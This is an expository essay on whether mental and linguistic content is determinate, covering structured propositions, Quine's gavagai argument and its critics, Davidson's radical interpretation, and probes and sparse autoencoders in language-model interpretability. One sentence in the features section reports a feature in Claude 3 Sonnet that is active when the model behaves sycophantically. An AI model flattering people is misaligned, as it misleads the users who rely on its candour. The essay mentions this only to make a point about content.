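# Is Content Determinate? Meaning in Propositions and in Learned Features

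## What it means for content to be determinate

In the philosophy of language and mind, the content of a word, thought or other state is what it is about, or what it represents as being the case. The word "rabbit" is about rabbits, and the belief that snow is white represents snow as white. Content is determinate when some fact makes one assignment of content correct and its rivals incorrect. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. W. V. Quine argued in 1960 that no fact decides between rival translations of a foreign word, such as his invented example "gavagai". Neural network researchers have since faced a similar question in trying to work out what a network's internal states represent.

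What makes a word, an ordered pair, or a direction in a language model's activation space about one thing rather than another? English speakers could have used the word "rabbit" for cabbages. An ordered pair is a two-item list in which the order counts. Someone could use the pair of Socrates and the property of being human to stand for Socrates being human, or equally for his not being human. A direction in activation space is, roughly, a pattern among the numbers inside the model. A pattern that grows stronger when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge may also correlate, more loosely, with bridges in general or with the words "Golden Gate Bridge".

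Philosophers call the thing that carries content the vehicle. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe a vehicle as an internal symbol, signal or aspect of activity whose function is to encode content. The content is the external condition that the vehicle represents, which may be an object, a property, a relation or a whole proposition. Different vehicles can share a content, as "rabbit" and the French "lapin" do, and a vehicle's content can change while its shape stays the same. So examining only the letters or numbers that make up a vehicle usually won't reveal what it represents. A theory of content should explain, to use an example from Williams and colleagues, why a state represents cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

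Words and sentences have content in somewhat different ways. A name or a noun has reference, as "Socrates" refers to Socrates and "rabbit" to rabbits. A sentence has truth conditions, the conditions under which it is true. "Socrates is human" is true if and only if Socrates has the property of being human. If we know what the words in a sentence refer to and how the sentence combines them, we can work out its truth conditions. But knowing when whole sentences are true may not settle what their individual words refer to, and Quine's argument relies on this.

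### Propositions

A German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who says "Snow is white" have said the same thing. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Structured Propositions* (1997, revised 2024). Those who believe in propositions hold that both speakers have said a non-linguistic item, the proposition that snow is white. On this view, the proposition is also what people believe when they believe that snow is white. The proposition itself is true or false, and sentences are true or false only because they express it.

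In *Why the Traditional Conceptions of Propositions can't be Correct*, Soames shows why we must distinguish between what someone believes and their believing it, both of which we call "belief". We are talking about a proposition when we call John's belief true or say that it follows from another belief, but about a state of John when we call his belief irrational or unshakable.

It is uncertain whether a single kind of thing can do all these jobs. The general entry on propositions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher David Lewis's suspicion that our conception of a proposition is "something of a jumble of conflicting desiderata".

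On one view, propositions have parts. The sentence "Jason loves Patty" expresses a structured proposition made up of Jason, the loving relation and Patty, in an arrangement that resembles the grammar of the sentence. One can write it as [j[L[p]]]. The same parts in a different arrangement make a different proposition, that Patty loves Jason. Supporters of the view disagree about what the parts are and what binds them together. *Propositions* (Crawford, 2005) distinguishes a Russellian version from a Fregean one, named after Bertrand Russell and Gottlob Frege. Jason himself can be a part of the proposition in the Russellian version, while in the Fregean version the part is a sense, meaning a way of presenting him.

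The rival view treats propositions as unstructured. It identifies the proposition a sentence expresses with the set of possible worlds, or ways things could have been, at which the sentence is true, or equivalently with a function from worlds to truth values. This view is simple and fits well with the logic of necessity and possibility, but it assigns the same proposition to sentences that seem to differ in content. "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" are both true at every possible world, so they express the same proposition. Worse, if belief is a relation to propositions, then anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that there is no greatest natural number. Structured propositions avoid this result because they can differ in their parts. The property of being a bachelor, for example, is part of the proposition about bachelors but not the one about brothers.

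The choice between these views matters for determinacy because it settles how many rival contents there are. If propositions are sets of worlds, the content that bachelors are unmarried is the same as the content that brothers are male siblings, since both hold in every world. If propositions are structured, the two contents differ, and some fact about a state has to determine which one it has. So the more finely contents are divided, the more it takes to fix which one a state has.

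Soames denies that structure alone can fix content. On his account, an ordered pair or any other formal structure represents nothing until someone predicates with it, that is, uses it to represent a thing as having a property. Crawford cautions separately that it is often unclear whether theories of this kind are meant as accounts of what propositions really are.

### Indeterminacy, underdetermination, vagueness, ambiguity

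Suppose two accounts conflict and all the possible evidence fits both. If some fact makes one true and the other false, the evidence merely underdetermines the choice between them, but if there is no such fact, the choice is indeterminate. Moore makes this distinction in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* and describes how Quine classifies his own examples.

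Quine counts conflicts within natural science as underdetermination. Two theories might give space different geometries and compensate by disagreeing about how bodies shrink and stretch as they move. No measurement could separate them, yet on Quine's view one of them is right. In a milder, everyday kind of underdetermination, the evidence at hand doesn't settle the question, but more evidence could. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them and weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does.

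Quine's own example of indeterminacy is reference. Suppose two accounts of what a language's predicates stand for both fit everything its speakers do. Quine holds that nothing further could make one of them correct. But Moore points out that Quine does not deny all facts about reference. If a predicate denotes rabbits, then it is a fact that it does, and it might not have if the world had been different. According to Quine, no fact settles the choice between that account and an equally good rival.

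For Quine, a tie in the evidence shows indeterminacy about reference but only underdetermination in physics, and a comparison in George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, brings out the extra premise this requires. "This man is the father of that child" reports a natural relation between two people, which holds or fails to hold whether or not anyone can find out. If "this word refers to rabbits" reported a hidden relation of the same sort, a tie between two hypotheses about reference would leave open whether one of them is right. Quine thinks there is no such relation. For him, to say what another person's word refers to is only to propose a pairing of that person's words with our own, and if two pairings fit the behaviour equally well, there is no further fact that makes one of them right. Someone who thinks reference is more like paternity can therefore grant Quine all his ties in the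 evidence and still reject indeterminacy.

Vagueness is different from the indeterminacy Quine describes. "Bald" has borderline cases, men of whom it is neither clearly true nor clearly false, but nobody takes these as a reason to think the word is about something unrelated to hair. Some philosophers do explain vagueness as a small, local indeterminacy between many slightly different sharp meanings, but Quine's rival interpretations differ from each other much more than those meanings do. Ambiguity is also different. "Bank" has two established meanings, the side of a river and the place that holds money, and a fact about the speaker usually settles which one is meant.

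### Interpreters and users

An interpreter, such as a field linguist or a researcher who labels the patterns in a neural network, assigns contents to someone else's words or states from outside. A user is the agent or system that uses the word or state in its own thinking or processing. One person can be both, but the two positions differ, as George's discussion of Quine illustrates. Quine holds that an English speaker named Smith could correctly be interpreted as referring to something other than rabbits by "rabbit". He has no such doubts about his own word, and considers it trivial that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. He says this as someone already speaking the language, not as a conclusion from studying his own behaviour and picking the best translation, since he has to be speaking some language before he can translate anyone.

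Content is fixed independently of an interpreter if it would still be fixed without any outside observer. In the foreign speaker's case, this means that the word would have had one content even if no linguist had ever visited. A philosopher can accept this and still think that content is by its nature discoverable. Donald Davidson, Quine's student, held roughly that the facts about meaning are those an interpreter could discover, whether or not one ever comes along.

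Content can't be independent of its users in the same sense, because what speakers do with a word may be what gives it content. If no one had ever spoken English, "rabbit" would be only a noise. Content can be independent of users in a weaker sense, since they need no opinion about what their words or states are about, and any opinion they have may be wrong. A child uses "rabbit" well without a theory of reference.

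The ordered pair has no user until somebody adopts it for some purpose. The direction in the network is the hard case, because researchers interpret it from outside but the network's later layers also compute with it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes from the philosophical literature the view that a state's content depends partly on such downstream consumers, and not only on what causes the state. It is debatable whether a layer of arithmetic uses a state in anything like the sense in which a speaker uses a word.

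### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, from the previous layer's list. In symbols, *a*ₗ = *f*ₗ(*a*ₗ₋₁), where *a*ₗ is the activation vector at layer *l* and *f*ₗ is the function that layer computes. A list of *n* numbers specifies a point in a space of *n* dimensions, so people speak of activation space and of directions in it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, has somewhat over 10,000 of these numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) at a middle layer.

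Early work on image classifiers suggested that single units in a network might each encode one visual attribute, such as red or a vertical edge. This mostly doesn't hold in larger models. Many researchers now suppose that a network encodes each feature across many units, as a direction in activation space, and that these directions are nearly perpendicular. A feature's strength is then roughly how far the activation vector extends along its direction.

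They call these items features, but the word is ambiguous. As Williams and colleagues note, "feature" sometimes means a neuron or a direction inside the model, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. The first is a vehicle and the second is a content. Someone who switches between these senses can seem to have shown what a direction represents merely by naming it. Joshi and colleagues use "feature" in a purely geometric sense, for a subspace (one direction or several taken together), and require separate evidence for what it means. This usage is safer because a feature might not represent anything. Chalmers mentions one in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic, and points out that one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery.

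Researchers can investigate what a network encodes by training a probe, a classifier that takes a layer's activation vectors as input. To look for cats, they train the probe to distinguish the vectors produced by pictures of cats from those produced by other pictures. If it does well, information about cats is available at that layer. Joshi and colleagues insist that this is all it shows. In their example, a probe may establish that the activations *h* predict whether a model will refuse a request, *y*, in symbols *p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*), without establishing that the model represents refusal there. Something earlier in the network could be producing both the activations and the refusal.

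An intervention goes further than a probe. Researchers set the activations at one point to a chosen value, leave the rest of the computation alone, and compare how often the model refuses before and after the change. A difference shows that changing the activations there alters refusal on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found the only mechanism of refusal. Researchers use probes to study what causes a state, which Chalmers calls upstream, and interventions to study its downstream effects.

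A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a small network that researchers train to reproduce another network's activation vectors after passing them through a very wide middle layer in which almost every unit must be zero. The result is a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on, and a recipe for writing each activation vector *a* as a sum of a few of them:

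*a* ≈ *b* + *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + *s*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector and nearly all the strengths *s* are zero. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Their largest autoencoder, as Chalmers describes it, had 34 million units, with only about 100 active at a time. One unit responded mainly to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the bridge kept coming up in the model's answers.

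That evidence, from both upstream and downstream, strongly supports calling the unit a Golden Gate Bridge feature. But the unit can also respond to other bridges, and its name came from outside the model. Only just under half of the units seemed to have a clear interpretation, and Claude itself did some of the interpreting. Joshi and colleagues add that a sparse autoencoder finds one set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, without ruling out that other sets would too.

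## Quine: no fact decides between rival translations

More than one translation can fit everything that speakers do, and Quine (1960) based his case for indeterminacy on that possibility in *Word and Object*. He revised the case over the next three decades. "Ontological Relativity" (1968) focuses on what words refer to, and "On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation" (1970) gives a separate argument about whole sentences. Late in life, Quine (1992) restated the position in *Pursuit of Truth* and separated the part he thought controversial from the part he thought obvious. All these versions go back to the same imagined fieldwork.

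### Radical translation

Quine imagines a linguist translating the language of a people whom no outsider has met. She has no interpreter and no related language with recognizable words to help her. Quine calls this radical translation. He concedes that nobody translates under such pure conditions, because linguists can usually recruit a chain of interpreters, but he removes that help to show how little evidence there is for what words mean. The linguist's only evidence is what she can observe of the speakers' surroundings, actions and speech.

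A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a tentative translation. To test it, she has to ask "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and note whether he assents, dissents or does neither. Suppose the language has sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker volunteers only one of them at a time, so by only listening she would never learn that he would also agree to "Animal" whenever he said "Rabbit".

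First she has to work out how the speaker signals assent and dissent, and gestures can mislead. Quine imagines that the answers are "Evet" and "Yok" and that she can't tell which means yes. She can repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him, and if he usually answers "Evet", that word probably means yes. She can also reply to his remarks with each word in turn and see which one he takes more calmly. These tests give her only a working guess, which she'll drop if everything she builds on it goes badly.

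The linguist needs to know what prompts the speaker's assent, because a speaker can assent while a rabbit is present without the rabbit prompting it. Someone who knows that a friend is away tracking a giraffe will assent all day to a sentence saying so, whatever is in front of him. Quine defines prompting with a before-and-after test. A stimulation *s* belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence *S* if there is another stimulation *s*′ such that the speaker would dissent from *S* after *s*′ and would then assent to *S* after *s*. Exchanging "assent" and "dissent" gives the negative stimulus meaning. The stimulus meaning of *S* is the ordered pair of the two, for one speaker at one time, with a limit on how long a stimulation may last.

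A stimulation here is a pattern at the sensory surfaces, such as the light reaching the eye over a few seconds. Quine ties assent to stimulations rather than to rabbits because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same assent as a real one, and a real rabbit in bad light might prompt none.

Even so, the match between "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" is never exact. Quine imagines a local fly that lives around rabbits, which the natives know about and the linguist doesn't. If both saw a blurred movement in the grass with one of these flies above it, a native would say yes to "Gavagai?" but the linguist would give no answer to "Rabbit?". Quine thinks that nothing in behaviour shows whether the fly is part of what "Gavagai" means or just something the natives know about rabbits, and that the question is unreal. The linguist settles for a close match and attributes the remaining differences to interference.

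The method works well only for what Quine calls observation sentences, on which speakers agree outright when they witness the occasion. "Red" is a good example and "Rabbit" a fairly good one. "Bachelor" is a bad one because a speaker's assent depends on what he knows about the man in front of him, so its stimulus meaning varies widely between speakers.

Two people share no nerve endings, so it is unclear in what sense the linguist and the native receive the same stimulation, a flaw that bothered Quine for years. Davidson proposed locating the stimulus in the world, at the nearest shared cause of both people's responses. Quine eventually dropped the demand for shared stimulation. On his later account, the linguist imagines herself in the native's place, notices that he says "Gavagai" where she would have said "Rabbit", and tries the word out on others. The plain fact that remains is how smoothly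 conversation and negotiation go when people use a given manual of translation. Quine accepted that this makes manuals better or worse rather than flatly right or wrong.

The linguist can also use assent and dissent to identify some of the logical words. A native expression can be translated as "not" if adding it to a short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent. It can be translated as "and" if speakers assent to a compound formed with it exactly when they would assent to each part. But Quine found no such test for "all". Whether all rabbits are timid depends on which objects the word "rabbit" is true of, which patterns of assent don't reveal.

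Most sentences are not closely tied to what is happening when they are spoken. To translate them, the linguist breaks the sentences she has recorded into recurring segments, treats the segments as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine calls these pairings analytical hypotheses. Together they make up a dictionary and a grammar, which yield a translation for every sentence of the language, including those nobody has yet uttered. She tests the system by talking to people, and a baffled look or an irrelevant reply suggests that she has made a mistake. She also has to balance considerations that have no common measure, such as how strange a belief she is willing to attribute to the speakers to keep their grammar simple. Quine sees little reason to expect that two linguists working separately would produce interchangeable translation manuals.

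### What "gavagai" refers to

Even if the linguist is right that "Gavagai", as a one-word remark, tells people that a rabbit is there, the term "gavagai" may not be true of rabbits. Quine points out that it could be true of undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear still on its rabbit, or of rabbit stages, brief slices of a rabbit's life. He adds that it could refer to the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits, or to rabbithood. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and a rabbit stage, so all these readings fit the same pattern of assent. Pointing doesn't help either, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

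To test whether "gavagai" means a rabbit part, the linguist can point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask, "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" An ear and a foot are different parts, so a yes rules out parts, but only if the native expression that she translates as "is the same as" means that. A rival linguist can translate it as "is part of the same rabbit as" and also expect a yes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. For someone who thinks "gavagai" means a rabbit stage, an encyclopedia entry on Quine, *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*, gives the translation "a rabbit stage of the same series as".

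Plurals and number words need the same treatment. When a single rabbit sits in the grass, the natives use an expression that the first linguist translates as "one gavagai". A rabbit has many parts, so the linguist who favours parts can't take the expression to mean that one rabbit part is present. He takes it to count the rabbits that the parts belong to. The manuals then compare as follows.

| Native expression | Rabbit manual | Part manual | Stage manual |
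|---|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part | rabbit stage |
| "is the same as" | is identical to | is part of the same rabbit as | is a stage of the same rabbit as |
| "one gavagai" | one rabbit | parts of one rabbit | stages of one rabbit |
| plural of "gavagai" | rabbits | parts of more than one rabbit | stages of more than one rabbit |
| Expected answer to "same?", pointing twice at one rabbit | yes | yes | yes |
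| Expected answer to "same?", pointing at two rabbits | no | no | no |

The linguist can't settle the translation of "same" before that of "gavagai". Her evidence about "same" is how people react to sentences that contain words like "gavagai", and she needs to translate one word to test her translation of the other. Quine says this also applies to articles, pronouns and the verb "to be". Together with "same", they form a single apparatus for talking about objects, which the linguist has to translate as a whole.

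Quine also gave an example from a real language, Japanese. The phrase for "five oxen" contains a numeral, a word called a classifier that is used with animals, and a word for ox. A grammarian can attach the classifier to the numeral, so that together they make a form of "five" used for animals, and treat the last word as true of each individual ox. Or she can treat the last word as a mass term like "cattle" and read the classifier as "head of". Either way, the phrase means five oxen, but the last word refers differently.

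Philosophers call this the argument from below because it begins with the parts of sentences. Nimtz (2005) reduces it to two premises in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*. The first is that only facts about speakers' verbal behaviour determine what their words refer to. The second is that, for any language, all those facts together are compatible with indefinitely many radically different assignments of reference. It follows that many different assignments are equally correct. Quine first called this conclusion the inscrutability of reference, but later preferred "indeterminacy" because "inscrutability" suggests a fact that exists but is hard to discover.

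### Evans's objection

Gareth Evans attacked the second premise in "Identity and Predication" (1975). He argued that a linguist can discover what "gavagai" is true of without relying on a word for "same", because ordinary predicates already reveal it. Suppose speakers combine "gavagai" with their word for white, and they assent to the compound when they see a white rabbit but dissent when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" were true of rabbit parts and the other word simply meant white, the white foot would be a white gavagai, and they should assent in the second case too.

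Negation adds to the difficulty. Saying that a gavagai isn't white is different from saying that there is no white gavagai about. On the part manual, some gavagais of the brown rabbit with the white foot are white and others aren't, so speakers should be willing to accept both "white" and "not white". In fact they only call the gavagai not white. Whether they use the colour word or its negation depends on the colour of the whole animal, and Evans took this as a good reason to say that the term is true of whole animals.

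A Quinean can answer by changing the translation of the colour word as well. If that word means "part of a white rabbit" when it goes with "gavagai", it no longer applies to the foot of a brown rabbit, and the part manual again predicts what the natives do. But the natives presumably use the same word for huts and clouds, so the translator needs a more general phrase, something like "part of a white whole", and some way to stop the foot from counting as a whole itself. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine along these lines, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They argued that a translator can always find some further adjustment, and that the only objection to it is that it is odd.

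Evans thought a theory of meaning should explain how speakers manage to use their words as they do, not just match their verdicts. If nothing anyone says in the language ever depends on which part of a rabbit is in question, then bringing in parts explains nothing about the speakers. Quine can't easily dismiss this objection, because he lets simplicity count elsewhere. When two theories of the world make exactly the same predictions, he is willing to accept the elegant one as true and dismiss the clumsy one's alien terms as meaningless. He therefore needs a special reason why simplicity shouldn't also decide between translations that mention rabbits and translations that mention rabbit parts. His reason, which depends on the first premise, is that there is nothing about meaning beyond behaviour for the simpler manual to be right about.

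Because a rabbit has many parts, the translator has to adjust "same" and the plurals, and Nimtz observes that the objections concern those adjustments. Quine came to prefer proxy functions, which need no such adjustments. A proxy function pairs each object with exactly one stand-in, and all names and predicates are reinterpreted accordingly. Davidson used the same device. Nimtz objects even to this version, because speakers tie some of their utterances to a particular segment of a scene, not just to the whole scene, and a behaviourist has to count that as part of how they use words. He argues that only rather exceptional proxy functions are consistent with such facts, so someone who accepts Quine's first premise can still reject the second.

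### Whole sentences

All the gavagai manuals translate the natives' remark as amounting to the claim that a rabbit is there. They differ in how they translate a word, but the differences cancel out within the sentence. Quine came to consider this kind of indeterminacy "trivial and indisputable". He reserved "indeterminacy of translation" for a stronger claim, and noted that he hadn't coined "gavagai" to illustrate that claim.

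The stronger claim is about whole sentences. Two manuals might both fit everything speakers are disposed to do, yet translate the same native sentence into English sentences that are not interchangeable. Switching between the manuals from sentence to sentence would produce incoherent speech. The differences in how they translate one sentence would be offset by differences in how they translate others, but only across the language as a whole.

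Examples are hard to give because radical translation is rare, and Quine doubted that anyone would complete it twice for the same language. He thought Edwin Levy's constructed case, based on measurement in a non-standard geometry, was plausible. He was less happy with Gerald Massey's, in which the second manual swaps affirmation with denial, "and" with "or", and "all" with "some", so that the two manuals conflict on every sentence. The second manual works only if the translator assumes that speakers are denying the sentences they volunteer, and Quine saw no reason to assume that.

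In his 1970 paper, Quine offered a more general argument, known as the argument from above because it starts with whole theories. It relies on his view that experience never tests a scientific sentence on its own. When an experiment's result contradicts a prediction, a scientist can give up the hypothesis, or keep it and blame the instruments or a background assumption. Scientists can therefore arrive at different theories, A and B, that agree on every possible observation.

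Now suppose two linguists who both believe A translate a native scientist. They agree on how to match his observation sentences with their own. One then reads his theoretical sentences as stating A, and the other as stating B. The second linguist thinks B is awkward, but people do believe awkward theories. Nothing the native would say or do under any stimulation favours one reading over the other. Quine concludes that there is no fact about which theory the native holds.

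Noam Chomsky objected that this is only the ordinary underdetermination of theory by evidence, which physicists also face without anyone inferring that there are no facts about electrons. Quine replied that translation is underdetermined twice over. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the reply, once people adopt one theory of nature, they have settled what all the physical facts are according to their own theory. The two linguists both accept A, yet they can still choose freely what to attribute to the native. Quine, a physicalist, also held that nothing happens in the world without some physical change. If the complete physical truth leaves the choice between two translations open, then on his view no fact makes either translation correct.

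Quine was never as sure what to say about rival theories in physics as he was about rival translations. He reports vacillating between calling only one's own theory true, while one is using it, and calling both true, and he thought the choice was largely a matter of words. But he held that rival theories describe the same world, and that there may well be more to that world than people can find out. He thought nothing like this was true of meaning. In his view, two conflicting manuals needn't even contradict each other, since each can be taken as defining its own translation relation.

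Robert Kirk raised a dilemma for the argument from above, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports. If agreement in stimulus meaning is the only fact about correct translation, then theoretical sentences have no uniquely correct translation, and the appeal to rival scientific theories was unnecessary. If there may be other facts about correct translation, then the two linguists merely lack evidence, as Chomsky said. Also, the linguists agree about all of the native's behaviour, but the physical facts include what goes on in his brain, which might well differ depending on whether he reasons with A or with B. Quine needs a reason to think that such differences are irrelevant to what the native means.

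### The behaviourist premise

Both arguments therefore need the premise that behaviour exhausts the facts about meaning. Quine agreed with critics who said that indeterminacy followed from his behaviourism, and denied only that this was a reason to give up behaviourism. He wrote that behaviourism is optional in psychology but unavoidable in linguistics.

His defence starts from how people learn to speak. A child observes what others say and in what circumstances, then tries out words, and others approve or correct her. Quine calls the occasions on which others can judge a speaker's words checkpoints. A child who does well at all of them has mastered the language, whatever passes through her mind in between. He infers that there is "nothing in linguistic meaning" beyond what observers can glean from overt behaviour in observable circumstances. In *Word and Object* he had compared speakers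 to bushes clipped to the same shape, whose twigs and branches run differently inside.

The philosopher Alex Byrne has replied that what people learn from behaviour need not be fixed by behaviour. How we find out about a thing usually doesn't tell us what it consists in. Physicists learn about particles from instrument readings, but few of them think particles are just readings. A child might likewise use behaviour as evidence for something further, such as what other people have in mind when they talk. She can go beyond that evidence and still be right if she and her teachers are innately disposed to draw the same conclusions. Quine himself provides some support for this reply. He says that bodies were the first objects people came to recognise, and he traces this to innate standards of similarity. If every child naturally picks out whole animals, every child will take "rabbit" to be about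 rabbits, even though what she has heard fits rabbit parts equally well.

Quine could answer that this shared tendency doesn't affect whether someone counts as knowing the language. A child who somehow took "rabbit" to be about rabbit parts, and made all the compensating adjustments, would pass every test, and other people would rightly say that she knew English. That seems true, but it concerns how people judge mastery. To draw a conclusion about meaning, Quine has to assume that tests for mastering a word can detect everything involved in meaning a particular thing by it, and his opponents reject that assumption. The facts of language learning do support the weaker conclusion that any difference in meaning between words must be one that someone could pick up from public evidence together with whatever learners bring to it. That conclusion is compatible with there being a fact about what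 "gavagai" means.

George finds a difficulty at an earlier stage, in the notion of assent. If assent is inward agreement, observers can't see it, and Quine can't count it among his public data. Quine once suggested identifying assent with the activation of certain muscle fibres, including those used in speech, but people don't observe one another's muscle fibres in conversation either. Elsewhere he settled for the outward word or gesture, which he called surface assent. This is public, but a gesture isn't always a verdict on whether a sentence is true. In one of Quine's own examples, a native looks at a rabbit's ears and dissents from "Gavagai?" because he thinks the linguist is asking whether he has a clear shot. To discount that answer, the linguist has to know how the native understood the question, which already requires interpretation.

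### The home language

These arguments apply to English as well as to exotic languages. Given two rival manuals for one such language, an English speaker could translate an English sentence into it with one manual and translate the result back with the other. This would produce a perverse translation of English into English that still fit everyone's behaviour. Quine could then doubt what his fellow English speaker Smith means by "rabbit", and Smith could equally doubt what Quine means, so it seems that nobody's words have a settled meaning.

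People ordinarily know what they mean, but they could not if there were no fact about what they mean. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock have all treated this as a reason to reject Quine's argument.

In "Ontological Relativity" Quine accepted that indeterminacy also applies to the home language. He said that what a word refers to is always relative to a manual of translation. In the later book he added that speakers can choose the simplest manual, which translates each word of their language as itself. He called this taking the home language at face value. Relative to that manual, what "rabbit" refers to is settled.

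Taking one's own words at face value stops a regress. If someone could say what "rabbit" refers to only by translating it into a second language, the same question would come up about that language's words, and so on. Taking one's own words at face value also explains why speakers can't use Quine's argument to discover that their own words refer to nothing in particular, since they have to take the words "rabbit" and "part" for granted to make the argument. George separates the relativity of reference from its indeterminacy. A person could agree that what others refer to is relative to a manual and still believe that only one manual is correct.

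But taking the home language at face value doesn't explain what makes "rabbit" a word for rabbits, or identify any difference between a speaker and a neighbour who uses the word in exactly the same way. Nimtz thinks that accounts of reference that stop at "'rabbit' denotes rabbits" avoid the problem. If reference is a real relation between words and things, and Quine's two premises hold, then someone who says that Gene Kelly was the greatest dancer ever is no more talking about Gene Kelly than about Mount Everest. Nimtz adds that the same would then be true of people's thoughts, because people often say just what they think.

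## Davidson: content is what an interpreter could find out

Davidson agreed with Quine that what people observably say and do settles whatever there is to know about what they mean, but he gave the fieldworker a different job. Quine's linguist writes a manual that pairs native sentences with English ones. A person can know that one sentence translates another without knowing what either means. Someone who speaks neither German nor Italian, for example, can learn that "Der Schnee ist weiss" translates as "La neve è bianca." Davidson's interpreter has to say what the native sentences mean, which she does by stating in her own language when they are true.

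Davidson set out the project in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). He imagined an interpreter who starts without knowing the speakers' language or the details of their beliefs. He asked what she could know that would let her understand them, and how she could come to know it from evidence that doesn't presuppose understanding them. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983) he went further, claiming that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything about what a speaker means and believes. If all the evidence such an interpreter could gather is compatible with two answers, then on Davidson's view no further fact makes one of them right.

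### Sentences held true

Quine tried to treat assent as outward behaviour, whereas Davidson lets the interpreter start from the attitude of holding a sentence true. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas acknowledge in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that this attitude already has something to do with meaning, but the interpreter can recognise it before she understands the sentence. For example, a visitor to a foreign court can see that a witness sincerely accepts a statement without knowing what it means.

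Suppose Kurt, a German speaker, holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him then. After many such observations, the interpreter can generalise that German speakers hold "Es regnet" true at a time if and only if it is raining near them then. She takes this as support for a different claim, that "Es regnet" *is* true, when a German speaker utters it, if and only if it is raining near the speaker. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because people make mistakes about the weather. She wants the theory that fits best overall, so she accepts some exceptions.

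But whether someone holds a sentence true depends both on what it means and on what she believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and have the usual beliefs about emeralds, or she may mean blue and be wrong about their colour. An interpreter could infer the belief from the meaning, or the meaning from the belief, but she starts out knowing neither.

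Davidson's solution is for the interpreter to hold belief roughly constant while she works out meaning. Following the principle of charity, she assumes that the speakers are mostly right by her own standards, at least about what is plainly in front of them. So when they hold "Es regnet" true in the rain, she supposes that they believe it is raining. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence, by which she looks for consistency among a speaker's beliefs, and a principle of correspondence, by which she assumes that speakers respond to the same features of the world as she does.

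Quine also used charity, mainly as a warning that a translation is probably bad if it makes speakers say silly things. For Davidson, interpretation can't begin without charity. He later described it as making speakers intelligible, which sometimes means attributing an error to them. If someone sees a convincing fake rabbit and calls it a rabbit, a sensible interpreter attributes a false belief to him rather than changing the interpretation of his words.

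In the 1973 paper, the interpreter works in three stages. She first looks for the native expressions that behave like "not", "and", "all" and "is identical to", and so reads the structure of ordinary logic into the language. Then she turns to sentences like "Es regnet", which speakers hold true at some times and not at others, depending on their surroundings. Last, she interprets the sentences on which speakers disagree or whose acceptance doesn't vary with the surroundings. The first stage already rules out some of Quine's translation manuals, because the interpreter settles on a word for identity before she asks what the nouns are true of.

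### A truth theory for one name and one predicate

The interpreter can't list the meanings of a language's sentences one by one, because there are infinitely many. In *Truth and Meaning* (1967), Davidson asked for a theory that shows how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. He argued that a sentence's meaning can't be an object it refers to, in the way a name refers to its bearer. He made two assumptions that he found reasonable: logically equivalent terms refer to the same thing, and swapping a part for another with the same reference doesn't change what the whole refers to. It follows that all true sentences refer to the same thing.

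So he borrowed a device from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for a formal language by starting from its smallest parts. Take a language with the name "Wilt", the predicate "is tall", and words for "not" and "and". Four axioms are enough:

1. "Wilt" refers to Wilt.
2. For any name *N*, the sentence "*N* is tall" is true if and only if what *N* refers to is tall.
3. For any sentence *S*, "Not: *S*" is true if and only if *S* is not true.
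4. For any sentences *S* and *T*, "*S* and *T*" is true if and only if *S* is true and *T* is true.

By axiom 2, "Wilt is tall" is true if and only if what "Wilt" refers to is tall. By axiom 1, "Wilt" refers to Wilt. So "Wilt is tall" is true if and only if Wilt is tall. Axiom 3 then implies that "Not: Wilt is tall" is true if and only if Wilt is not tall, and the same steps give the truth conditions of every longer sentence.

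Results of this form, known as T-sentences, look trivial when the theory is in the same language as the sentences it describes, but not when a theory in English describes German sentences.

Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, builds a theory of the same kind and asks whether it needs reference. With one name and one predicate it doesn't, since a single axiom could give the truth condition of "Wilt is tall" directly. Ten names and ten predicates make a hundred simple sentences. Covering them takes a hundred axioms if each sentence has its own, but only twenty if each name and each predicate does. Someone who learns an eleventh name can also understand ten new sentences straight away, which is roughly how people learn languages. Once the language has a word like "something", the theory has to specify what predicates are true of, because some of the things that run may have no name.

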